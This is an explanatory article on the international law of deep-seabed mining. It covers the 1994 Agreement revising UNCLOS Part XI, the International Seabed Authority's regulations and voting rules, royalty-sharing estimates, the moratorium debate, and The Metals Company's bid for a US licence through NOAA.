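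The end of the Cold War helped bring about the change, but the push for it had begun earlier. Chile's delegate later recalled that Chile had called for revisions to Part XI in 1986, and that the Group of 77 had offered in 1987 to talk to any interested country, whether or not it had signed the treaty. The Group repeated the offer on 1 September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall opened. The collapse of the Soviet bloc then weakened the case for a planned mining economy and made a market-based text easier to accept. In the resolution that adopted the 1994 Agreement, governments gave "a growing reliance on market principles" as a reason for reconsidering the rules.

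Industrial countries had little need for seabed metal in the near future, but they wanted the rest of UNCLOS, which covers navigation, fishing, coastal zones and dispute settlement. They also had reason to worry that the Authority would set its first precedents without them. Still, the United States was the most reluctant to negotiate. When UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar proposed talks in 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker replied that his government would not join a wide discussion until it was confident of "constructive market-oriented results".

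### Fifteen rounds of consultations

Pérez de Cuéllar began informal consultations in July 1990 with about thirty countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany. The participants identified nine problems, similar to those the Reagan administration had named in 1981. By 1992 they broadly agreed on how to handle five: the Authority's costs, the Enterprise, decision-making, the review conference and technology. They settled for general principles on production limits, help for land-based producers and the financial terms of contracts, and postponed the details until mining became likely. They dropped the ninth problem, the environment, because they no longer considered it controversial.

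The talks opened to all countries in 1992, under Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, and between 75 and 90 delegations took part. In August 1993 a small group circulated a draft known as the Boat Paper, after the picture on its cover. Satya Nandan of Fiji chaired the group, whose core members also came from Australia, Brazil, Germany, Indonesia, Italy, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. The UN kept no official record of the consultations, so outsiders know about them largely from participants such as Nandan, who is the first author of the history by Nandan and colleagues.

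On 16 November 1993, Guyana became the sixtieth country to ratify UNCLOS, which meant the treaty would enter into force a year later, with or without a deal. The hardest questions, which remained open until April 1994, were what would trigger the start of the Enterprise's operations and whether developing countries should have their own voting bloc in the Council. The deal gave developing countries that bloc.

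UNCLOS contained no procedure for amending it before it entered into force, and 60 countries had already ratified the old text, so the drafters chose a separate agreement that overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. Any country that ratifies UNCLOS after July 1994 accepts both. A country that had ratified earlier could sign under a simplified procedure and would be bound a year after the Agreement's adoption unless it objected. Governments could also apply the new terms provisionally from the day UNCLOS entered into force, which let the Authority start work under the revised rules.

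The General Assembly adopted the 1994 Agreement on 28 July by 121 votes to none. Colombia, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Russia, Thailand and Venezuela abstained.

### What the Agreement changed

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) keeps the common heritage principle but sets aside, article by article, many of the provisions negotiators had based on it.

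| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the Enterprise | Members lend or guarantee the cost of one complete mine | No member has to finance any of its mining |
| Starting the Enterprise | A separate body that can mine alone | The Secretariat does its work at first; its first mining must be through joint ventures |
| Enterprise's advantages | Up to ten years without payments; a reserved share of production | The same obligations as any contractor |
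| Reserved areas | Kept for the Enterprise or developing states | Kept, but the company that gave up the site has first refusal on a joint venture there |
| Technology | Companies must sell it if the Enterprise cannot buy it elsewhere | Buyers use the open market; the Authority may ask companies and sponsors to help |
| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling; world trade rules on subsidies apply |
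| Application fee | $500,000 | $250,000 for exploration or exploitation alone |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | Due only from commercial production; the Council sets the amount |
| Royalties and profit shares | Fixed schedules | No fixed schedule; rates must be in the range for similar mining on land |
| Harm to producers on land | Production limits and possible compensation | No limits; an assistance fund from miners' payments and voluntary gifts |
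| Review conference | Three-quarters of members could bind all | Abolished; ordinary amendment procedures apply |
| General policy | The Assembly sets it | The Assembly sets it together with the Council |

The first-refusal rule also lets the company that contributed a reserved area apply to work it if the Enterprise has not applied within 15 years, provided the company offers in good faith to include the Enterprise as a partner. The 15 years start when the area is reserved or when the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later. The Enterprise is not yet independent, so the period has not started for any reserved area.

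The new Finance Committee has received less attention than the Enterprise but could matter as much. It has 15 members and decides substantive questions by consensus. Until the Authority can pay its own administrative costs, the five largest contributors to its budget each have a seat. The Assembly and the Council must base decisions with financial implications on the Committee's recommendations and take its advice into account when deciding how to share the proceeds of mining. A single large contributor can therefore hold up a formula for sharing those proceeds.

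Power also moved from the Assembly to the Council. On any financial matter, or any matter within the Council's competence, the Assembly must base its decision on the Council's recommendation. If the Assembly disagrees, it can only send the matter back to the Council.

Two provisions favoured companies that were ready to begin work. The American consortia would count as financially and technically qualified if their sponsoring state certified that they had spent at least $30 million, a tenth of it on the site in question. They would also get terms no worse than those of the registered pioneers. Russia abstained partly because it thought these provisions favoured the United States.

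The second was the two-year rule. A state whose company intends to apply for an exploitation contract can ask the Council to finish the necessary regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the treaty and any provisional rules. Oxman presents this as the answer to an American complaint that the Authority could block mining of other minerals by not writing rules for them. The drafters had postponed most of the financial detail on the ground that mining was far off, but the two-year rule let any one interested state demand it at short notice, as Nauru later did.

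The Agreement changed only the mining rules for the Area, so it left Article 82 unchanged despite a complaint about it in 1981. That article requires payments for production on continental shelves beyond 200 miles.

### How a mining plan passes

The Council decides most questions by consensus if it can. If it has to vote on a question of substance, the decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority of any chamber (a bloc within the Council) can block it. The major consumers, investors and exporters each have a chamber of four members. The developing countries that represent special interests and those that hold regional seats together form a fourth chamber. Developed countries with regional seats vote but belong to no chamber.

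Three members of a four-member chamber can block an ordinary decision by voting against it. Industrial countries were likely to control the consumer and investor chambers, so the change gave them the protection Malone had asked for. The Agreement also guarantees a seat in the consumer chamber to the state that had the largest economy on the day UNCLOS entered into force. That was the United States, and because the date is fixed, another country can't claim the seat by overtaking it.

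If the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a mining plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. Suppose all 36 members vote and 34 want to reject the plan. If the other two are both in the four-member investor chamber, that chamber has no majority for rejection, so the plan passes. Oxman says three votes are needed to save a plan, but by the wording of the Agreement two are enough. Thirteen votes from anywhere in the Council would also save the plan, since they leave the opponents short of two-thirds.

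If the Council does nothing, the plan normally passes after 60 days. If the Commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve the plan, but only under its ordinary voting rule. The Commission's recommendation therefore matters a great deal, and it requires only a simple majority. If all 41 current members voted, 21 experts could send a plan to the Council with this protection.

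The 1982 text already contained a presumption in favour of applicants. Under Article 162, the Council could reject a plan that the Commission recommended only if every member, apart from the applicant's own sponsors, agreed to do so. The 1994 rule is slightly less generous to miners on this point. But under the 1982 text, a company with an approved plan still had to get a share of the production ceiling, and the 1994 Agreement removed that requirement.

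### A rescue or a surrender?

Most delegates at the UN General Assembly's *101st Meeting* (1994), which voted on the Agreement, described it as a rescue of the treaty. Malaysia said it left the common heritage principle intact. Italy thought a treaty for countries of every region and economic system was well worth the concessions. There is good evidence for this view. Without a deal, UNCLOS would have entered into force with almost no industrial members, alongside a rival set of mining licences. Now 171 states are parties, nearly three times as many as in November 1993, although some would probably have joined anyway.

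Iran voted in favour but stated the opposite reading most clearly. Its delegate said that an independent Enterprise was the main means of putting common heritage into effect, and that it was hard to see how the Enterprise could ever compete without guaranteed finance or reserved production. He also complained that the longer exploration phase would leave the benefits of mining uncertain for about two more decades. Cuba, which mines some of the same metals on land, regretted losing the protection of the 1982 limits but also voted in favour because it wanted the Authority to begin work.

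The 1994 Agreement kept the ban on appropriation, the need for the Authority's permission, the reserved areas and the duty to share proceeds. These rules still prevent a company from legally claiming a site by getting there first. But the Agreement removed most of the provisions that would have made developing countries producers themselves, leaving something closer to a licensing system with a promise of royalties.

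Losing the money and technology for the Enterprise mattered less than it appears, because the loans were to come from governments that had never agreed to lend, and the technology from companies whose governments had stayed out of the treaty. The loss of voting power was more serious. The 1982 treaty would have let three-quarters of the members rewrite the terms after watching the first mines operate, but the 1994 Agreement requires consensus in the Council before an amendment to the mining rules can go ahead. If mining ever became extremely profitable, the countries that profited most could block changes to the terms. Even changes to the payment system would apply to an existing contract only if the contractor chose them.

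States also disagreed about what the principle meant. Russia argued in the debate that seabed minerals were open to all states on an equal footing, and that no group of states could control the activities of others. Indonesia, speaking for members of the Group of 77, replied that mining could take place only within UNCLOS and the Agreement. The vote did not settle the matter for countries that stayed outside them.

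### What the concessions bought

The United States co-sponsored the resolution, voted for it, signed the Agreement and became a provisional member of the Authority. President Bill Clinton sent the treaty and the Agreement to the Senate in October 1994, but the Senate did not consent. Provisional membership ended for every country on 16 November 1998, so the United States lost its membership and could no longer sponsor the consortia for which the drafters had written special terms.

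Some governments had seen this risk. Mexico told the UN General Assembly that revising Part XI did not guarantee that the countries that had asked for the revision would ratify, and it refused to sign until it saw better signs that they would. The Agreement needed 40 states to enter into force, including seven from the group with early mining investments. At least five of those seven had to be developed countries, a condition the Group of 77 had sought as an assurance of good faith. Iran pointed out that the Agreement could therefore enter into force with only five developed countries from that group. It entered into force on 28 July 1996 without the United States.

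Developing countries could have required American ratification before the agreement took effect. That would have protected them from making concessions for nothing, but it would also have let 34 US senators, enough to defeat a treaty, block the agreement for every other country. They instead chose a condition that other industrial countries could meet. As a result, the text contains nearly everything Reagan asked for, and the United States can get most of it by joining at any time.

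The concessions won over America's partners. All seven other countries in the 1984 understanding became parties to UNCLOS, and Article 137 forbids parties to recognise mineral rights acquired outside Part XI. An American licence could still exclude other Americans, but the foreign governments that Congress had relied on to make it exclusive now had a treaty duty not to recognise it.

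## What has the Authority done with its powers?

The Authority has opened the Area to exploration but not to mining. It adopted regulations for exploring nodules in 2000 and signed its first contracts in 2001. It then adopted exploration regulations for sulphides in 2010 and crusts in 2012. It began work on exploitation regulations in 2014 and is still negotiating them.

The exploration system does what it was designed to do reasonably well. Contractors survey the seabed and its wildlife, report every year and train people from developing countries. They also have to give back part of some areas as they learn which parts they want, which makes it harder to hold a huge area just to keep rivals out. In July 2026 the Council received reports that Germany's geological survey was giving up 75% of its sulphide area and South Korea a third of its crust area, as Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle record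 in *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

Sissel Eriksen, who chairs the Legal and Technical Commission, told the same session that most contractors were following their plans satisfactorily but many had spent far less than projected. The contractors blamed the lack of exploitation rules. That may be true, but an exploration contract is also a fairly cheap way to keep an exclusive hold on a site in case metal prices rise.

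The Authority's main environmental achievement is its plan for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In 2012 the Council closed nine large blocks to mining, and in 2021 it added four more. Together they cover almost 2 million square kilometres, more than the area under all 31 exploration contracts combined. Most of the blocks lie around the edges of the zone because contractors already held much of the nodule-rich centre. Planning for other regions has been slow. The Commission completed a draft plan for the northwest Pacific only in July 2026, according to Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority’s Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight*.

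Several of the institutions in the treaty barely exist. The Enterprise has a budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028 together, a tiny fraction of what one mine would cost. In 2012 Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Council decided the next year that it was too early for the Enterprise to operate independently.

The Economic Planning Commission is supposed to assess the harm to countries that mine the same metals on land. It has no members, and in July 2026 the Council again failed to agree on how to elect them. UNCLOS also requires the Assembly to review the whole regime every five years. The Assembly completed its only review about a decade ago, and in July 2026 it postponed the second for another year.

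### How companies came to hold reserved areas

Under UNCLOS, a reserved area can go to the Enterprise, to a developing state, or to a company sponsored by a developing state and "effectively controlled" by that state or another developing state. The treaty does not define effective control.

In 2008 Nauru Ocean Resources, sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining, sponsored by Tonga, applied for reserved areas in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Both were then subsidiaries of Nautilus Minerals. The Council approved their applications in July 2011, and each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres. The Metals Company now owns both companies, so it holds sites that other contractors had surveyed at their own expense and handed over for the benefit of poorer countries.

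Companies sponsored by Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, Jamaica and China have also obtained reserved areas. China counts as a developing state, so the state-owned China Minmetals qualified.

These contracts were possible because the Authority in practice accepted a legal test of control. Nauru Ocean Resources is a Nauruan company, Nauru's law applies to it, and Nauru certified that it controlled the company. Under an economic test, control would depend on who owns the shares, supplies the money and appoints the managers, which would point to Canada.

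In July 2026 the Netherlands and Canada presented a draft standard meant to avoid this choice by focusing on who can actually direct the company. Council members supported the approach but have not agreed on a text. Some want the Authority to review ownership, voting rights and financing throughout a contract, while others worry that developing countries would have to pay for the extra paperwork. The standard would accompany the exploitation regulations, so it could affect whether these companies can mine their sites.

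The sponsors have a good argument. Nauru told the Council in 2010 that countries like itself lacked the money and technology to mine, and could take part only by working with private companies. The 1994 Agreement had removed the funding that would have let the Enterprise mine on their behalf. Without foreign partners, most reserved areas would probably have stayed idle. The partnership also gives a small country bargaining power, because a foreign company can't get into a reserved area without a developing state.

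Critics reply that the bargaining is very unequal. The Maui Nui Makai Network, a Hawaiian group that attends the Authority's meetings, warned in July that contractors could take advantage of Pacific states that lack the means to control them. The problem is real, but Nauru and Tonga did not necessarily make a bad deal, because their alternative was probably no deal.

### What a sponsoring state owes

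Nauru was also worried about what it might have to pay if something went wrong. At its suggestion, the Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, what the law requires of a sponsor. The Chamber gave its advisory opinion on 1 February 2011.

A sponsoring state has a duty of due diligence, which means it must make a serious effort to supervise its company but does not have to guarantee the result. A contract with the company is not enough to meet this duty. The standard is higher for riskier work, so mining requires more care than exploration, and the standard can rise as knowledge improves.

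The Chamber also listed duties that the state must carry out itself:

- help the Authority to control activities in the Area
- take precautions where there are plausible signs of serious harm, even if the science is incomplete
- apply the best environmental practices
- make sure that the company assesses its environmental impact
- provide guarantees if the Authority issues an emergency order to protect the environment
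- give people who suffer damage a way to claim compensation.

Rich and poor sponsors have the same basic duties. The Chamber reasoned that lighter duties for developing countries would encourage companies to set up subsidiaries there, creating "sponsoring States of convenience", like the flags of convenience under which many ships sail.

The Chamber confirmed that a diligent sponsor is not liable for damage its company causes. This reassured Nauru, but it means nobody has to cover the rest if the company cannot pay in full. The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for such cases. Fifteen years later, Council members still describe liability as one of the main unsettled questions in the draft mining rules.

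The opinion is strict on paper, and both sponsors passed seabed mining laws after it, Tonga in 2014 and Nauru in 2015. Enforcing those laws is harder, because Nauru has only about 12,000 people and its officials would have to supervise industrial machinery 4 kilometres under water on the other side of the Pacific.

### Nauru and the two-year rule

On 25 June 2021, Nauru's president notified the Authority that Nauru Ocean Resources intended to apply to mine. This invoked the two-year rule and gave the Council until 9 July 2023 to finish the exploitation regulations.

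The Council missed the deadline. In March 2023, it had declared that nobody should mine commercially until the regulations were in place. That July, it set a new target of 2025 and agreed that, if an application arrived first, it would discuss at its next meeting what the two-year rule meant. It has also missed the 2025 target.

Governments disagree about whether the Council could refuse an application that arrived before the regulations were finished. Some read the rule's words "consider and provisionally approve" as leaving it no choice. Others say a duty to consider a plan includes the power to reject it, especially if the plan does not meet the treaty's environmental requirements. In February 2026, Greenpeace published a brief it had commissioned from Bombaka and Tippet, *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*. The brief calls the possibility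 of mining without regulations "highly contested" and adds that the Council and most states regard it as ruled out in practice. The Council's declaration is strong evidence of what its members want, but it cannot amend the Agreement.

No one has tested the rule, because in March 2025 The Metals Company turned to the United States instead of applying to the Authority. The deadline has passed but the rule still applies, so the next application would force the Council to decide.

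The notice sped up the negotiations, at least for a time, but it also helped organise the opposition. Palau, Fiji and Samoa launched an alliance for a moratorium in June 2022, a year after Nauru's letter. In July 2026 Nauru, which the Authority's records now call Naoero, complained that the talks still had no deadline.

### The draft rules after July 2026

The Council finished its second reading of all 107 draft regulations in July 2025, but brackets still marked disputed wording throughout the text, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code*. In July 2026 it worked through a third revision but again adopted no regulations.

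Tsioumanis and colleagues report that delegates agree the Authority should consider a mining application only if the region has an environmental plan for that type of mineral. Delegates also support a general rule against monopolies, with the details in a separate standard. One observer organisation wants that standard to cover the volume of minerals; the size, location and number of contract areas; and any other arrangement that gives one state or company disproportionate influence.

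Rules on testing are harder to settle. The current proposal would require a company to run two trials. Before applying for a contract, it would test its equipment on a reduced scale to learn what damage the machines cause. After receiving the contract, it would run a pilot mine to show that the full system worked and stayed within environmental limits. Some delegates consider two trials too expensive. Delegates also disagree about when to grant exemptions, and about whether the Council must approve the move from pilot to commercial production or can leave that decision to the Commission.

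Other open questions include who can order an emergency halt, how companies must consult nearby coastal states, and whether companies should pay for environmental damage that nobody yet knows how to price. PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026) reports that the Commission pointed to large gaps in the data it needs to set environmental limits.

The main outcome of the July session was the Council's request that the Secretariat circulate a draft roadmap by 31 October 2026. Members have until the end of the year to comment, so that the Council can discuss the plan in March 2027. The roadmap is supposed to contain milestones for "timely adoption", but the Council did not set a date for adoption, partly because some members prefer not to have one. Malawi wants the timetable to depend on progress rather than on the calendar, and Greece said the work was not a race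 against time.

The Council must also adopt these regulations by consensus, which lets a small number of determined members hold them up.

### From mine revenue to one country's share

The Authority has never had mining income to distribute, but its consultants have worked out how it might do so. The leading royalty proposal would charge 2% of the value of the metals for the first five years of commercial production and 6% after that.

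Dividing the money requires a second formula. In 2022 the Authority published a study of splits based on population and national income. In 2025 the economist Dale Squires proposed a version that shifts money from high-income states to poorer ones and accounts for each country's vulnerability to outside shocks.

Bombaka and Tippet combine the 2% and 6% royalty with Squires's formula and assume that six nodule mines open. The example below uses their figures for 2036 to 2056, when all six mines would be at full output, to show how Zambia's share is calculated.

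| Step | Calculation | Millions of 2018 dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from six mines | 6 × 2,675 | 16,050 |
| Royalty | 6% of 16,050 | 963 |
| Authority's running costs | fixed | −13 |
| Compensation for producers on land | 25% of 963 | −240.75 |
| Left to share | 963 − 13 − 240.75 | 709.25 |
| Zambia's share | 0.4% of 709.25 | 2.84 |

Zambia would receive $2.84 million a year, or 0.014% of its current economic output. That is roughly 13 cents for each of its about 21 million people. Brazil would get $23.6 million, the average African country $3.4 million and Nauru $0.2 million. In the first years, with three mines paying 2%, Zambia would get $281,000.

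A small state's share depends heavily on the formula. An equal split of the same $709 million among 171 countries would give each about $4.1 million, twenty times Nauru's share under Squires's formula. A split strictly by population would give Zambia about $2 million and Nauru little more than $1,000.

Greenpeace campaigns for a moratorium, so the numbers need checking. The main inputs trace back to work for the Authority. The royalty rates come from the MIT model that its members use in the negotiations, and the country shares come from Squires's report to its Finance Committee. The revenue estimate is less direct, because Bombaka and Tippet took a 2023 academic paper that used the MIT model to study two mines and scaled its results up to six. Six is their own guess, and their scenario opens the first mines in 2028, which now looks too early.

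The brief also contains some errors, though none affects the example above. It gives compensation for 2031 to 2035 as $365 million when its own method gives $126 million, although the final total is right. It gives the companies' share of revenue in those years as 94%, but its figures work out to 96%. It also overstates the Authority's income for the period by applying a flat 4% royalty to all six mines, even though by its own timetable every mine would still be paying 2% in 2031 and 2032.

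A more important omission is the "equalisation measure", a proposed extra charge on contractors that pay little or no income tax at home. It would stop state-owned companies from gaining an advantage over private ones that pay tax. If profits were a fifth of revenue and the Authority took a quarter of them from every mine, it would collect about $800 million more a year, and Zambia's share would rise to about $5 million. At the 1982 treaty's 12% royalty, Zambia's share would be $5.7 million. Even if mining cost nothing and the Authority could take the industry's entire annual revenue of $16 billion, Zambia would receive $64 million, about 0.3% of its economic output. The brief is right that the sums are small for each country, but this is mostly because the whole industry would be small next to the economies of 171 countries, and only partly because the royalty is low.

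The money left to share could also be much less than $709 million. Bombaka and Tippet subtract nothing for the Enterprise. Oceans North, a Canadian conservation group, told the Council about a study that estimates losses to mining on land at up to $1.9 billion in a peak year. The $241 million for compensation in the example would cover about an eighth of that. The two studies may assume different amounts of mining, and not every country that loses money would qualify for help. But if the losses are anywhere near that size, the Authority would have to choose between compensating poor countries that mine on land and paying a dividend to everyone.

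A sponsor's income from its contractor is separate from its share of the common pool. If Nauru charged its contractor $1 per tonne of nodules, it would receive $2.7 million a year from a mine that lifted 2.7 million tonnes annually, the size in the 1978 MIT brief. That is about thirteen times its share of the common pool. This helps explain why a sponsor might want mining to begin soon while many other members see little reason to hurry.

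### Cash payments or a common fund

If each country's share is tiny, pooling the money may make more sense. Zambia's 13 cents a person, for instance, would make no difference there. The Finance Committee has been developing a Common Heritage Fund, which would pay for research, training and other help for developing countries. A board would run the fund, with a scientific committee to advise it and an audit body to check its accounts. In the example, the fund could receive $709 million a year, which is more than forty times the Authority's annual budget and could pay for a great deal of ocean science.

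Governments that receive cash can spend it on whatever they need most, which may not be ocean science. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation that attends the meetings, pointed out that applying to a fund for money is very different from being entitled to it. Bombaka and Tippet add that the fund would be paid last, after the Authority's costs, the Enterprise and compensation, and that the proposals guarantee no one a minimum payment. That criticism is fair, though a minimum is hard to promise when the industry may never make a profit.

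Jamaica, Brazil and Costa Rica are willing to keep working on the fund as long as direct payments remain possible. The Assembly asked the Finance Committee to present the options to the Council in 2027. Several members want a decision before mining begins, which would be sensible because nobody will have income to defend yet.

### The call for a pause

By the end of the July 2026 session, 46 countries, just over a quarter of the Authority's members, opposed the start of commercial mining for now, by Tsioumanis and colleagues' count. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo joined the group during the meeting. It also includes Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Some of these governments want a formal moratorium and others a "precautionary pause"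 until scientists know more. In November, MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) described a push for a ban before that year's UN climate conference.

Their main argument is that mining could permanently damage ecosystems that scientists have barely studied. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, told the Assembly that patience is wise when the uncertainty is profound and the harm may be irreversible. The International Union for Conservation of Nature assessed molluscs that live only around deep-sea hot springs and reported that possible mining puts 62% of them at risk of extinction. This is a serious warning about sulphide mining, but these animals do not live on the nodule fields that companies want to mine first. The slow recovery of the 1979 test tracks is better evidence for those fields.

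In *Kingston's Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean* (2026), James Michel, a former president of Seychelles, argues for a pause on deep-sea mining. He says the pause would not have to be permanent, and that more than 900 scientists and 82 financial institutions support one. He admits that Seychelles, which has banned seabed mining in its own waters, has not joined the international call for a pause, and he urges it to do so.

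States that want the rules finished give several reasons. Nauru says that a moratorium has no basis in UNCLOS or the 1994 Agreement, and that precaution does not justify an indefinite ban. Japan points out that UNCLOS requires the Authority to write the regulations, and that contractors need legal certainty. Uganda says the rules are meant to make mining possible, not postpone it forever. China says that finishing the rules is the best response to countries that might mine on their own. The United States, which attends as an observer, told the Assembly that long delays and broad moratoriums also carry risks.

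Nauru has good grounds for saying that, under the treaty, mining is meant to happen eventually. But the treaty also requires effective protection of the marine environment, and a government can reasonably refuse to approve rules it considers inadequate for that purpose. China's argument is only partly convincing, because finished rules would give companies a reason to stay within the system but would not bind a country that never joined it.

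The 46 countries that support a pause already have one in practice, because the Council cannot adopt mining regulations without consensus. But the two-year rule makes this pause fragile. If a company applied tomorrow and the Commission recommended its plan, the 1994 voting rules would make the plan very hard for the Council to reject, even without regulations in place.

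## Can a country outside the treaty license mining anyway?

American law lets the United States license its own companies to mine the international seabed, and no international court can stop it. But the United States cannot make other countries respect these licences. By 5 December 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had issued no new exploration licence for the international seabed and no permit for commercial mining there. It was processing applications from The Metals Company and at least three others.

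### The Metals Company turns to US law

On 27 March 2025, while the Authority's Council was meeting in Kingston, The Metals Company announced that an American subsidiary, TMC USA, would seek mining rights under the 1980 US Act. The Act had seen little use for decades. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* lists no recovery permits and only two existing exploration licences, which date from 1984 and now belong to Lockheed Martin.

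President Trump signed Executive Order 14285 on 24 April. In it, he told the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, to speed up licences and permits for seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction. He also asked officials to study whether to buy metal from nodules for the national defence stockpile, and whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits was feasible. TMC USA filed its first applications five days later. The order cannot waive the conditions Congress wrote into the act, including the one on environmental harm.

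NOAA made the main procedural change in a rule of 21 January 2026. Previously, a company obtained an exploration licence first and applied for a recovery permit later, with a separate review each time. Under the new rule, a qualified company can apply for both together and receive both together, as Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) explains. TMC USA was the first to use this route. Its consolidated application has gone, or still has to go, through these stages:

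1. **Completeness.** NOAA checks that the application contains the required information. It found substantial compliance in March 2026 and full compliance on 28 April.
2. **Public comment.** NOAA published the application on 19 August, held an online hearing on 13 October and took written comments until 19 October.
3. **Certification.** NOAA decides whether the company is eligible for a licence and permit.
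4. **Environmental review.** NOAA publishes a draft environmental impact statement, takes comments on it and completes a final version.
5. **Decision.** NOAA grants or refuses the licence and permit, and sets their terms.

The company has a separate application to explore, but not mine, another part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. That application is further along, which has caused some confusion about what NOAA has approved. The sizes and tonnages below are the company's figures, taken from Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery in the Federal* (2026).

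| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | Exploration licence and recovery permit | Exploration licence |
| Size | About 65,000 km² | About 122,000 km² |
| Estimated nodules (wet) | 619 million tonnes | 1.02 billion tonnes |
| Certification | Not yet | 26 May 2026 |
| Environmental review | Follows certification | Announced 17 August 2026 |
| Licence or permit | None | None |

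News reports have also differed about the next step. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 9 November 2026), a Reuters report, said the company expected a decision on the licence and permit by mid-December. Three days later the company told investors that the coming decision was on certification of area A, according to *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations* (Hupp, 2026). The decision is much more likely to be on certification, because the act requires a final environmental impact statement before NOAA can issue a licence, and for area A even the draft comes after certification. In the spring the company expected the whole process to end by March 2027 (Ocean News, *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance*), which now looks optimistic.

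In November, the United States separately awarded exploration leases in its own federal waters, where nobody disputes that it controls the minerals. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 127,000 square kilometres.

### What NOAA still has to show

The environmental evidence is thin. In September 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service, a branch of NOAA, reviewed both areas and supported certification, but it called baseline data for the region "extremely limited". The company had collected such data for only part of area A, and it relied on NOAA guidance from 1981 for its monitoring methods. In its letter, reproduced in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit Applications and Consultation Requests* (2026), the Service also warned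 against issuing licences that NOAA would probably have to restrict later. Certification of area B is consistent with these concerns because it covers the company's eligibility, and a company explores partly to collect the missing data. A commercial permit for area A would need much stronger evidence.

Area A may also be larger than the act allows. A recovery permit may cover only as much seabed as the company needs for its first 20 years of production. Jones and colleagues use an estimate that a single commercial operation would mine about 400 square kilometres a year, which comes to 8,000 over 20 years. Area A is eight times that size. Some of it will be too steep or too poor in nodules to mine, and the company may plan to run several ships. Even so, Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* notes that the company's first application sought only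 about 25,000 square kilometres for recovery, and NOAA will have to justify the increase if it grants the whole area.

On 30 September 2026 the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued over the certification for area B. They say NOAA failed to release relevant material for public review, including studies of environmental effects and evidence that the company meets the act's requirements. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) presents this as a violation of the act's procedures, not of international law. That is probably the stronger argument in an American court, but it limits what the groups can win, because NOAA could release the documents, repeat the public review and certify the application again.

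American Metal Resources, SeaX and American Deep Sea Minerals have also applied for exploration licences. On 4 December Deep Sea Minerals (2026), a Vancouver company, announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas companies hold or seek under US law add up to about half the area already designated for mining under the Authority, according to a Mongabay analysis that The Maritime Executive republished in October. Most of the US applications arrived within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing contracts for 25 years.

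Some of the American claims overlap each other, areas under the Authority's contracts, and reserved areas. The act can settle overlaps between American applicants by giving priority to whoever filed first, but it can't settle the others because it can't cancel a contract the Authority gave to a German or Chinese contractor.

### The case for a right to mine

The American argument starts with the rule that a treaty binds only the countries that consent to it. The United States never joined UNCLOS, so it has no obligations under Part XI and does not need the Authority's permission. The United States still has to show that mining was lawful without the treaty.

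The United States relies on freedom of the high seas to argue that it can license mining. It is a party to the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which lists the freedoms of navigation, fishing, laying cables and pipelines, and flying over the water, but leaves the list open. The UN's International Law Commission, which prepared the draft, had considered including the freedom to exploit the deep seabed, but left it out because seabed exploitation had no practical importance yet. This history helps the United States a little because it shows that nobody banned mining in 1958, but it is weak evidence that governments had agreed to allow it.

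The main challenge to this argument is customary law, which binds countries even without a treaty. A customary rule arises when countries generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A country that openly and consistently objects while the rule is forming, known as a persistent objector, can remain exempt from it.

The United States has a long record of objection. It called the 1969 moratorium resolution non-binding and voted against UNCLOS in 1982. For several years five of its allies also had mining laws, so it was not alone. There is also very little directly relevant state practice, because no country has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

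### The case against it

Opponents start with the 1970 Declaration, which the United States voted for. It says that no state or person may acquire rights over the seabed or its resources that conflict with the future international regime, and that this regime will govern all exploitation. General Assembly resolutions are not normally binding, but a vote for one is evidence of what a government thinks the law is. Congress acknowledged the vote in the 1980 US Act.

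The main disagreement is over what the Declaration meant by "the international regime to be established". American officials expected a treaty that the United States would accept. On that reading, the regime never came into being for the United States. Most other governments reply that it was established in 1994, when UNCLOS entered into force, and that one country's refusal to join cannot keep the question open for everyone else.

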